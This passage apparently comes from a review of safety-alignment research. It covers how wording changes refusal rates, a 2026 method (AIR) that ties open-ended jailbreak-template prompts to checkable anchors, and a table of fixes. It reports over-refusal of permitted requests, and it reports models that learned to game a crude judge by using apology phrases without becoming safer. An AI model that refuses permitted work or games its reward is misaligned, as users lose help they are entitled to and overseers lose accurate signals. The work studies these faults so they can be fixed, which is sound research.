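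They first asked each model to state the user's aim, and compared responses only where the model had understood both versions of the request. Across 25 models, specific wording lowered the refusal rate by 17.5 percentage points and raised the rate of unsafe help by 10.7 points. Misunderstanding the request is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

The result is weaker under a stricter test. In cases where a model had recovered every part of the aim from both versions, refusals fell by 6.4 points, and the confidence interval reached zero. The labels also contain errors, and matched human reviewers' judgments on refusals 77% of the time in a sample weighted towards difficult cases.

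In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to remove this fault through training. They group different versions of the same request. Some versions, called anchors, have a fixed format such as multiple choice, so a program can check the answer reliably. The others are open-ended and often use common jailbreak templates, wordings meant to get around a model's safety training. Responses to these have to be judged by another language model, which is easier to fool than the program.

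Penalizing any performance gap between versions, the obvious method, can make the model worse on the stronger version instead of better on the weaker one. If a model handles 90% of the anchors and 50% of the open-ended versions safely, the penalty falls by the same amount whether the anchor rate drops to 80% or the open-ended rate rises to 60%.

Their method, anchor invariance regularization (AIR), makes the penalty one-sided:

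penalty = (average loss on the open-ended version − average loss on the anchors)²

The loss is the negative of the reward, and the training program treats the anchor term as a constant, so the penalty affects only the open-ended behaviour. If an open-ended version scores higher than the anchors, the penalty discourages it, on the assumption that the model has fooled the judge.

They trained Qwen-2.5-14B on safety, moral reasoning and maths together. These are the safety results on prompts that they built with different models and procedures from the training prompts:

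| Training | Prompts handled correctly | Requests handled correctly in every version |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 13.7% |
| GRPO with the two-sided penalty | 62.3% | 8.8% |
| GRPO with AIR | 88.2% | 60.8% |

The second column shows that a model with a high average can still fail on at least one version of most requests. GPT-5.2 handled 85% of the prompts correctly, but it got every version right for only 26% of the requests.

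In another experiment, they replaced the judge for open-ended responses with a crude rule that rewarded phrases such as "I am sorry". With GRPO alone, the model learned to use the phrases without becoming safer, according to a stricter judge. With AIR, the model also used them but became safer, because the anchors still provided a reliable signal.

The safety prompts come from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. A model that refused everything would also behave consistently across wordings, so these results don't show whether the trained model still answers permitted requests. A tester can check both consistency and whether the model answers permitted requests by writing each prompt in the two-by-two test in several wordings. The rates should hardly change between wordings, but the rate for detailed requests should change sharply between harmless and dangerous subjects. The designer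 still has to decide which changes count as wording, because a user's claim to be a nurse may be irrelevant under one policy and part of the condition under another.

### From symptom to repair

When a model fails on some prompts, the developer can use those prompts to repeat the ranking checks done before training. If the reward ranks a refusal above a good answer to a permitted request, the reward needs fixing. If the reward ranks the answer higher and the model still refuses, the cause lies in training or in something added afterwards, such as a classifier or a system prompt.

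Long instructions can cause over-refusal. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), models with detailed safety rules in the prompt tended to match harmless questions to forbidden categories that didn't apply. Giving the model only the rules relevant to each request worked better.

When the training data are at fault, adding matched pairs to them can help. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs that keep the same event or institution but change the request from explaining it to writing persuasive text about it. Adding these pairs sharply reduced refusals of permitted requests near the boundary, while refusals of the target requests stayed high.

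Following the wording can be a case of reward splintering, in which two features that went together in training later come apart. This table lists the main faults:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everywhere: high rates in all four cells | Few training examples in which refusing a permitted request loses; a detector with many false alarms; long safety instructions | Add matched permitted prompts with refusals as the worse response; raise the detector's threshold or grade the penalty; supply only the relevant rules |
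| Enforces nowhere: low rates in all four cells | A safety term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out; a penalty too small to outweigh helpfulness; a detector that misses hazards | Use a feature that combines the condition with the response; refit the weights against the total reward; lower the detector's threshold |
| Follows wording instead of the condition: rates that change when only the phrasing does | Phrasing and condition that almost always occurred together in training | Train on pairs that separate the two; tie open-ended versions to versions with checkable answers |
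| Satisfies the easy term only: bare refusals where a safe partial answer exists, or short wrong answers | Rescaling that magnifies the easy score in groups where no response earns the hard one | Give credit for the easy score only when the hard one succeeds; add worked examples or hints so that some responses succeed |
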